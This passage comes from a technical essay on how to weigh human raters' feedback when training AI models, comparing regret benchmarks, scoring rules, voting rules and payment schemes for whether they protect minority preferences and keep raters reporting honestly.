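The minority's situation here is closer to majority rule than to dictatorship. The comparison with a dictator fails because a dictator in Arrow's sense keeps the position whatever anyone prefers, whereas the best rater earns it through performance. If 60 of the 100 outcomes had favoured B, the 40 minority raters would have been the best. The system's output also doesn't have to copy the best rater. The equal average gives everyone the same weight and has lower regret than a copy would. And since 60 raters tie for best in the example, removing one of them changes almost nothing.

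The theorem also doesn't imply that developers have to settle for a single rater. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies it to reinforcement learning from human feedback and concludes that any voting rule meeting the other conditions must give one person all the authority. But the theorem applies only when there are at least three options. With only A and B, a majority vote satisfies every condition. With more options, the usual solution, described in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, is to let the ranking of two options depend partly on preferences about others, as the Borda score does.

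The outcomes in the example already come from a fairer kind of dictatorship, a random one in which everyone has the same 1 per cent chance of deciding. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study such lotteries in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, for cases where each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that a single model can match the lottery's expected effect on everyone, or come arbitrarily close. In the example, that model would choose A about 60 per cent of the time. The update learns from the same lottery but ends up giving the minority almost no weight, even though the minority has a 40 per cent chance of deciding each outcome.

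### Adding a rater who forecasts the others

The best defence of Hao and Duan's scheme is that the example violates its assumptions. In their model, a report is a belief about the outcome, so a rater who reports 1 is predicting that the customer will certainly choose A. All 100 raters are therefore poor forecasters, and the system should rely on a better one.

Suppose a 101st rater always reports 0.6. This rater loses 0.24 per round and is clearly the best of the 101. A system with no regret against this rater has to keep its label near 0.6 in the long run. The table shows the final label if exactly 60 per cent of outcomes favour A and the step size suits the length of the run.

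| Rounds | Final label without the forecaster | Final label with the forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.993 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 0.999 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | Above 0.999 | 0.60 |

The defence works, but slowly. The 60 raters start with 60 times the forecaster's weight, so in the 100-round run the label rises to about 0.90 before it starts to fall. The minority's own weight still drops below 0.4 per cent by the end of that run. Their preference affects the label only because the forecaster reports it, and if the forecaster left, the label would again be close to 1.

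A forecaster doesn't have to be accurate to beat the raters who report their own taste. Someone who knows nothing about the population and always reports 0.5 loses 0.25 per round, which is less than any of those raters lose. A rater who wrongly believes that only 30 per cent of people prefer A loses 0.33, which is still less. If nobody forecasts better, the label moves towards 0.30 and favours B, against the wishes of the majority. The comparator therefore reflects the population's preferences only if some rater forecasts them well.

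The defence also works only if raters report probabilities. A rater who knows the split but can answer only A or B does best by always choosing A, which loses 0.40. If the rater tried to convey the split by choosing A at random 60 per cent of the time, the loss would rise to 0.48. A real forecaster would also have to know the split on every kind of prompt.

### Who chooses the raters and the outcomes?

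*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes two ways raters can provide evidence about a community's views. They can be good at detecting those views, like the forecaster, or they can form a representative sample, in which case an equally weighted average estimates the community's split. Coyne considers sampling the default.

An equal average represents the population only as well as the sample does. Suppose the population still divides 60 to 40 in favour of A, but the developer happened to recruit 30 raters who prefer A and 70 who prefer B. The equal average is then 0.30 in every round, however many rounds there are, and it loses 0.33 per round. The best rater loses 0.40, so the average still has negative regret against that rater, even though it favours B, which most people like less.

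Performance weights have the advantage of revealing that the pool leans the wrong way. The pool's make-up affects only the starting label, which then moves according to the outcomes. After 100 rounds with 60 outcomes for A, the update would move the label from 0.30 to about 0.97, which is in the right direction but past the true split.

The outcomes therefore have to be representative instead, and customers' choices may not be. Suppose the 100 raters match the population perfectly, but only 12 of every 60 people who prefer A pay for the product, compared with 18 of every 40 who prefer B. Then 40 per cent of paying customers prefer A. If 40 of the 100 outcomes favour A, the label falls from 0.60 to about 0.02, and the preference of the population's majority now nearly disappears from it. The regret formula can't reveal this problem, because it measures both the system and the best rater against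 the same customers' choices.

Other ways of collecting outcomes have similar effects. If the developer records one outcome per conversation, someone who has ten conversations a day counts ten times as much as someone who has one. Similarly, if the model always answers A and half of those who prefer B stop using it, 75 per cent of the remaining users prefer A. Even a perfect forecaster of the outcomes would report 0.75, and the people who left would no longer affect the result.

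A representative pool of raters can also matter for reasons other than accuracy. Under what Coyne calls the authority model, raters help decide how a system should behave because they represent the public. Coyne argues that a lone annotator lacks this authority, but that a randomly chosen, representative group can have some if the developers agree to give it weight. On this view, raters should not lose influence for failing to predict customers' preferences, just as citizens should not lose their vote for backing the losing side.

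Coyne's extension model suits the best-rater comparator much better. In this model, raters stand in for designers who can't judge every case themselves. If the outcomes are the designers' own verdicts, the best rater is the one who most often agrees with them, and matching that rater is a sensible aim. One of Coyne's examples is OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project. Its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used agreement with their own labels to help select raters. Coyne objects to mixing the models. If the aim is to learn what the community thinks, removing raters who disagree with the designers defeats the purpose. Presenting the result as the public's judgement can also make the designers seem less responsible for choices that were largely theirs.

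### Published criticism of single standards

Most of the relevant criticism concerns expert standards and single "correct" labels, not regret. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, gives an example from text simplification. Academic and clinical experts often overestimate how much people with intellectual disabilities will understand, so a text that meets the experts' standard can still be too hard for its intended readers. A system that matched the best expert would make the same mistake. The remedy here is to change the outcome being measured, by testing whether the intended readers understand the text. An expert who predicted their understanding well would then be a good comparator.

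Experts may not settle disagreements among ordinary raters either. Jafari and colleagues cite work by Gordon and colleagues in which expert labels often added new disagreements that reflected professional perspectives. They argue that averaging can't resolve the differences they found among psychiatrists, so their criticism also applies to the equal average.

The closest published parallel to the 60/40 example is a simulation by Ivey and colleagues. They simulated 150 raters in two groups, with 80 per cent in the larger one, and gave each of 500 items five labels. As the groups disagreed about more items, older methods, including majority voting and several that estimate each rater's competence, stayed accurate about the majority's opinions but became less accurate about the minority's. Ivey and colleagues warn that a developer could mistake capable raters who disagree systematically for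 poor ones. One older method's competence estimates had a correlation of 0.58 with the true values, compared with 0.81 for their own method, which infers a separate correct label for each group. The simulation somewhat favours their method because it assumes that everyone in a group shares one opinion.

Replacing the best rater with a majority vote wouldn't protect the minority. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset in which raters label posts as hateful, offensive or neither and highlight the words behind their decision. On posts that divided the raters, three models gave the majority's label about 70 per cent of the time. Careless reading doesn't seem to explain these disagreements. The words raters highlighted overlapped about as much when their labels differed (0.586 on a scale from 0 to 1) as when their labels matched (0.568). Some pairs of raters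 highlighted exactly the same words but chose different labels, which suggests they drew the line between hateful and offensive in different places.

A single fixed standard makes it easier to repeat a test and compare two systems. *The Consensus Trap* reports that many AI teams resist diverse pools of raters because they fear that subjective judgements will introduce bias and make models harder to reproduce. But developers can also get a repeatable score from the full distribution of opinions. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes shared tasks (competitions between research teams on the same data) that compare a model's predicted distribution of labels with the one observed among raters. One measure they use is the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. In the 60/40 example, the equal average would score 0 and the reweighted label about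 0.79, where 2 is the worst possible score. The measure needs several raters for each item, and it rewards matching the population only if those raters are representative of it.

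## Whether raters report honestly under each comparator

The comparator affects what raters have reason to report. A system has to give influence to accurate raters to match its best rater, so a rater who wants influence tries to look accurate. If the comparator is instead the policy with the highest average utility, the system has to respond to how strongly raters feel, so they gain by overstating their feelings. Whether a rule is truthful, meaning that no rater gains by misreporting, depends on what raters want. Different researchers have assumed that raters want a large total weight, a large share of the weight, or a policy close to their own taste.

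### Why squared loss rewards honesty

Suppose a rater believes that the first answer is better with probability $b$ and reports $x$. The squared loss that the rater expects is

$$b(1-x)^2 + (1-b)x^2 = (x-b)^2 + b(1-b).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and $(x-b)^2$ is zero only when $x = b$, so an honest report gives the lowest expected loss. A rater who believes 0.7 expects to lose 0.21 by reporting 0.7 and 0.30 by reporting 1. Statisticians call a loss with this property *proper*.

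Absolute loss, the distance between report and outcome, isn't proper. If a rater believes the outcome will be 1 with probability $b$ and reports $x$, the expected loss is $b + (1-2b)x$. This falls as $x$ rises if $b$ is above ½, so a rater who believes 0.51 does best to report 1. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, note that FiveThirtyEight rated pollsters mainly by absolute loss. They prove that under absolute loss, if experts want to maximize their weight, no algorithm that meets some mild conditions can be no-regret against the experts' true beliefs.

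### Linear and exponential updates

Roughgarden and Schrijvers study rules that multiply a rater's weight by a factor based on that rater's report and the outcome. If raters want the largest expected weight, such a rule is truthful exactly when the factor is a proper score. Hao and Duan's linear factor passes this test, since its expected value is

$$1 - \alpha\big[(x-b)^2 + b(1-b)\big],$$

which is largest at $x = b$. This is also the proof of truthfulness in both of Hao and Duan's papers. They add that a lower weight now means a lower weight in every later round. Raters can't raise their combined expected weight by colluding either, as Roughgarden and Schrijvers show, because each rater's part of the total is largest under honesty.

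If recorded outcomes are sometimes wrong, raters do best by forecasting the recorded outcome instead of the true one. With a 5 per cent error rate, a rater who believes an outcome has probability 0.9 should report 0.86. Hao and Duan prove that this adjustment never exceeds the error rate.

Hedge's factor, $e^{-\eta\ell}$, isn't a proper score. The exponential curve flattens as the loss grows, so a rater gains on average by risking a larger loss for a chance of a smaller one. Setting the derivative of the expected weight to zero gives the best report:

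$$\ln\frac{x}{1-x} = \ln\frac{b}{1-b} + \eta(2x-1).$$

How much a rater should exaggerate depends on the step size $\eta$. At $\eta = 2$, the large step size that Vovk and Zhdanov use to get their small regret bound, a rater who believes 0.7 should report 0.93. At $\eta = 0.03$, which suits Hedge with 100 raters and 10,000 rounds, the same rater should report 0.703. Hao and Duan are right that Hedge isn't truthful, but it is very nearly truthful when the step size is small.

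Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, prove a more general result for a family of algorithms that includes Hedge. Under these algorithms, a rater who wants to be chosen in future rounds never has reason to report far from their belief. If every report is within $\gamma$ of the rater's belief, each squared loss changes by at most $2\gamma$. When $\gamma$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, the total change is of order $\sqrt{T}$, so the system is still no-regret against the raters' beliefs.

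This makes it puzzling that Hedge's average regret didn't fall in Hao and Duan's 50-rater simulation, even though they used a smaller step size for longer runs. The simulated raters may have exaggerated more than was in their interest.

### Total weight or share of weight?

Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, object to the assumption that experts want a large total weight. Doubling everyone's weight changes nobody's influence, so Freeman and colleagues assume that experts want a large share of the combined weight. The objection also applies to Hao and Duan's model, in which each rater maximizes the sum of their own weights over all rounds, regardless of the other raters' weights.

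If raters want a large share of the total weight, even the linear update isn't truthful. Suppose 100 raters have equal weights, 99 of them report 0, and the last believes 0.5. If the outcome is 1, the other 99 all lose weight, so whatever weight the last rater keeps is a larger share of the total. The last rater therefore does better by reporting above 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.202$, the step size for a 100-round run, the best report is about 0.555, but the gain over reporting 0.5 is less than 0.1% of the rater's expected share. With the step size for 10,000 rounds, the best report is 0.505.

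Freeman and colleagues remove even this incentive by comparing each rater's loss with the weighted average loss. If $s_{t,i}$ is rater $i$'s share, the update is

$$s_{t+1,i} = s_{t,i}\Big[1-\eta\Big(\ell_{t,i} - \sum_j s_{t,j}\,\ell_{t,j}\Big)\Big].$$

The shares always add up to 1, so they need no rescaling. Each rater's next share falls linearly with their own loss, so reporting honestly maximizes it. Regret is at most $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$, slightly below the bound in Hao and Duan's theorem, so developers can adopt the more realistic assumption without weakening the guarantee. On readers' forecasts of 267 American football games from one season, the new rule did almost exactly as well as the linear update.

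It is harder to keep raters truthful when the comparator is the best fixed weighting. The exponentiated gradient algorithm, which would preserve the minority's influence in the 60/40 example, penalizes a rater in proportion to $(\bar{x}-y)\,x$, where $x$ is the rater's report, $\bar{x}$ is the weighted average report and $y$ is the outcome. This rewards raters for moving the average toward the outcome, so they can gain by exaggerating. Suppose a rater with little weight believes 0.7. If the average is 0.6, the expected penalty is proportional to $-0.1x$, and the rater does best by reporting 1. If the average is 0.8, the best report is 0.

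### Raters who look further ahead

Under Freeman and colleagues' rule, raters who care only about the next round have no incentive to misreport. Raters who look further ahead can gain by misreporting, though the gains were negligible in the examples Freeman and colleagues tried.

Giving a prize to the most accurate rater at the end creates a much stronger incentive to misreport. In an example from Frongillo and colleagues, an event has a 50 per cent chance of happening. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Alice is the best forecaster but can't win, because Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't. By reporting 0 or 1, she would raise her chance of winning to one half. In practice, the winner of a 2017 basketball forecasting contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, admitted to skewing their predictions.

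Lotteries can remove raters' incentive to misreport. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) gives the first no-regret method that is exactly truthful for raters who care about being chosen in any future round. Before each round, the method holds a new lottery for every past round. Each lottery picks one rater at random and gives them a penalty point with probability $\frac12 + \frac{\ell}{4}$, where $\ell$ is their loss in that past round. The method then follows the rater with the fewest points. A rater's report affects only their own points, and an honest report gives them the lowest chance of getting one. Regret is of order $\sqrt{TN}$, up to a logarithmic factor. For 100 raters, this is nearly five times the usual $\sqrt{T\ln N}$, ignoring constants.

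The proof assumes that raters see the rounds as independent. That is reasonable for separate football games but less so for customers' tastes. A rater who is unsure how many customers like blunt answers learns from each customer's choice, so today's outcome affects how well the rater expects to forecast tomorrow. Hao and Duan's claim about total weight over many rounds needs a similar assumption.

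Ensuring honest reports also adds more regret when the system hears from only one rater per round. Freeman and colleagues' rule for this case has regret of order $T^{2/3}$, and *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) shows that no choice of its settings improves that rate in the worst case.

### Wanting influence or wanting a result

Hao and Duan (2024) say that raters want to move the system towards their own preferences, but they measure raters' benefit by total weight. These aims can conflict when, for example, a rater likes blunt answers but believes that only 30 per cent of customers do. Reporting 0.3 protects the rater's weight, but reporting 1 moves the label further towards blunt answers. Weight has no further use in the last round, so a rater who cares about the label should report 1 then. If years of honest reports had earned this rater 90 per cent of the weight, reporting 1 instead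 of 0.3 would raise the label by 0.63. The update increases the incentive to lie by concentrating weight on one person.

It is more plausible that raters aim to maximize their total weight when it determines their pay and they have no stake in the answer, as with most questions about traffic or radio channels. Even then, Hao and Duan's proof covers only raters who judge a strategy by its expected total weight, which excludes those who would accept lower expected pay for a steadier income.

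There is also little direct evidence that people misreport to gain influence. Hao and Duan cite the "wet bias" of weather forecasters, who overstate small chances of rain, as an example. Roughgarden and Schrijvers instead attribute this bias to the public's dislike of being surprised by rain.

### Is the median truthful?

Hao and Duan call the median untruthful in their 2024 paper. But in their 2026 paper, they cite Moulin's classical 1980 result that it is truthful when preferences are single-peaked, and object only to its regret.

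Preferences are single-peaked if each rater has an ideal value and likes the result less the further it moves from that value in either direction. Suppose five raters want the label to be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Their average is 0.52, and the rater who wants 0.8 can raise it to 0.56 by reporting 1. The median is 0.5 and stays there if that rater reports 1. The rater can move the median only by reporting less than 0.5, which lowers it. With the median, no group of raters can misreport in a way that benefits all its members.

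The 2024 paper assumes instead that raters want their own report to be the median. If everyone else reports 0.2, a rater who reports a different number has no chance of being the median. So the raters can all settle on any number, whatever they believe. Each result is correct under its own assumptions. But the 2024 paper says that raters want a label close to their own preference. If they do, the median gives them no reason to misreport, while Hao and Duan's weighted average does.

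The median also matches one of the population comparators, the Condorcet winner. In the example, 0.5 is the Condorcet winner because three of the five raters prefer it to any higher label and three prefer it to any lower one. Like other majority winners, it may not reflect a minority's preferences.

### Misreporting in votes and for the worst-off

With only two answers, raters who care about the result have no reason to misreport under majority voting, because voting for the answer they like less can't help them. With three or more answers, other voting rules can give raters a reason to misreport.

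In the earlier example with camps of 51 and 49, B has the highest Borda score, 0.745 against 0.51 for A. If 48 of the 51 raters who prefer A falsely rank B last, B's score falls to 0.505 and A wins. This lie requires a lot of coordination, but a single rater can gain by lying under the von Neumann lottery. In the three-way cycle, the lottery gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.34, 0.32 and 0.34. If one rater whose true ranking is B, C, A instead reports C, B, A, the probabilities become about 0.327, 0.327 and 0.347, which makes the rater's last choice less likely and both of the others more likely.

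Under the max-min standard, people can gain by seeming worse off than they are. In the earlier X/Y example, max-min always chooses X, although group 2 much prefers Y. If group 2 claims that X is worth only 0.1 to it, max-min chooses X seven times in nine, and group 2's true utility rises from 0.4 to 0.51.

### What honesty costs in average utility

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study raters who care about the final policy and may answer comparisons as if they had different tastes. They prove that neither max-min training nor an existing method for maximizing average utility is strategyproof, meaning that a rater can sometimes gain by answering dishonestly. Under the second method, a single rater can ruin the policy almost completely by pretending to care strongly about a feature of the answers that nobody cares about.

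With $N$ raters and no payments, requiring truthfulness also limits what a method can guarantee to at most $1/N$ of the best average utility, even with unlimited data. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which a truthful voting rule with three or more options either always follows one fixed voter or only ever chooses between two fixed options. Following one voter can be terrible for everyone else, and the two fixed options may be worth almost nothing to anybody.

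For example, suppose each of 100 raters has a favourite answer that is worth 1 to them and 0 to the others, while a compromise answer is worth 0.9 to everyone. The best policy gives the compromise. Drawing a rater at random and giving that person's favourite is truthful, but its average utility is 0.01, which is 0.89 per round less than the compromise. If utilities are never negative, this random dictatorship always achieves at least $1/N$ of the best average utility, so it reaches the limit. It often does much better, as in the 60/40 example, where it achieves 0.52 of a possible 0.60.

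Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the limit by also assuming that the policy can adjust each feature of its answers independently, for example changing bluntness without changing length.

1. Estimate from each rater's comparisons how much that rater values each feature, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median across raters for each feature, allowing for those margins.
3. Choose the policy with the best worst-case result over the medians that remain possible.

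Without estimation error, the policy raises a feature if its median value is positive and lowers it if the median is negative. A rater who wants more bluntness than the policy gives is already above the median, so exaggerating doesn't change the policy. With estimation error, $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per rater, a rater can gain at most order $\sqrt{d/n}$ by lying, ignoring logarithms and a factor for how well the data cover the possible policies.

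On the same terms, the shortfall in average utility is of order

$$\sqrt{d/N} + N\sqrt{d/n}.$$

With 10 features and 100 raters, the second term doesn't fall to 0.1 until each rater has made ten million comparisons, ignoring constants. The first term shrinks as the number of raters grows, but this can't be true for every population. If 60 per cent of people value bluntness at 0.1 and 40 per cent at −1, the median is 0.1 and the average is −0.34. The method would then make answers blunter and lower average utility, however many raters took part. Average utility depends on how strongly people feel, and the median is hard to manipulate because it leaves that out.

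### Menus and payments

According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, when utilities are weighted sums of known features, every truthful rule in effect offers each rater a menu of possible results and picks that rater's favourite from it. The menu depends only on what the other raters report. A majority vote on each question the model will face and a random dictatorship both have this form.

The menu result also implies that honest reporting can be a rater's best strategy under personalization. If a rater's reports affect only the answers that rater receives, the menu contains every available policy, and an honest report selects the one that is best for that rater. This is no longer exactly true if the system also uses one person's reports to serve others, as in Park and colleagues' method, where raters share a set of learned features.

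Payments can give raters a reason to report honestly when the goal is to maximize average utility. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a provider trains one model for several clients and charges them for it. If the provider maximized total utility without charging, a client could usually do better by misreporting. Sun and colleagues therefore extend the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, which charges each client for the harm their report does to the others.

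Suppose client 1 gains 1 from answer A, while clients 2 and 3 gain 0.6 and 0.3 from answer B. A wins by 1 to 0.9, and client 1 pays 0.9. If client 2 claimed a gain of 0.8, B would win, but client 2 would have to pay 0.7 for a true gain of 0.6. Sun and colleagues prove that their version makes honesty the best strategy whatever the others report, and approximately the best when the inputs contain errors. The method suits companies buying a model more than it suits crowdworkers, who expect to be paid. It also measures utility in money, which favours wealthier clients.

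The table sets out when raters have reason to be honest under each comparator.

| Comparator | When honest reporting is compatible with it |
|---|---|
| Best fixed rater | Raters want total weight (linear update), a larger share next round (relative losses), or to be chosen in later rounds (lotteries, if rounds are independent); not if they care about the result |
| Best fixed weighting of raters | Not under exponentiated gradient, if raters want weight |
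| Policy with the highest average utility | Raters care about the result and the system can charge them; without payments, truthful rules guarantee at most $1/N$ of the best average |
| Condorcet winner | Raters care about the result, and there are only two answers or preferences are single-peaked |
| Best Borda score, or von Neumann winner | Raters care about the result and there are only two answers |
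| Best policy for the worst-off group | Not in general, if raters care about the result |
| Each rater's own best outcome | Raters care about their own answers, and their reports affect nobody else's |
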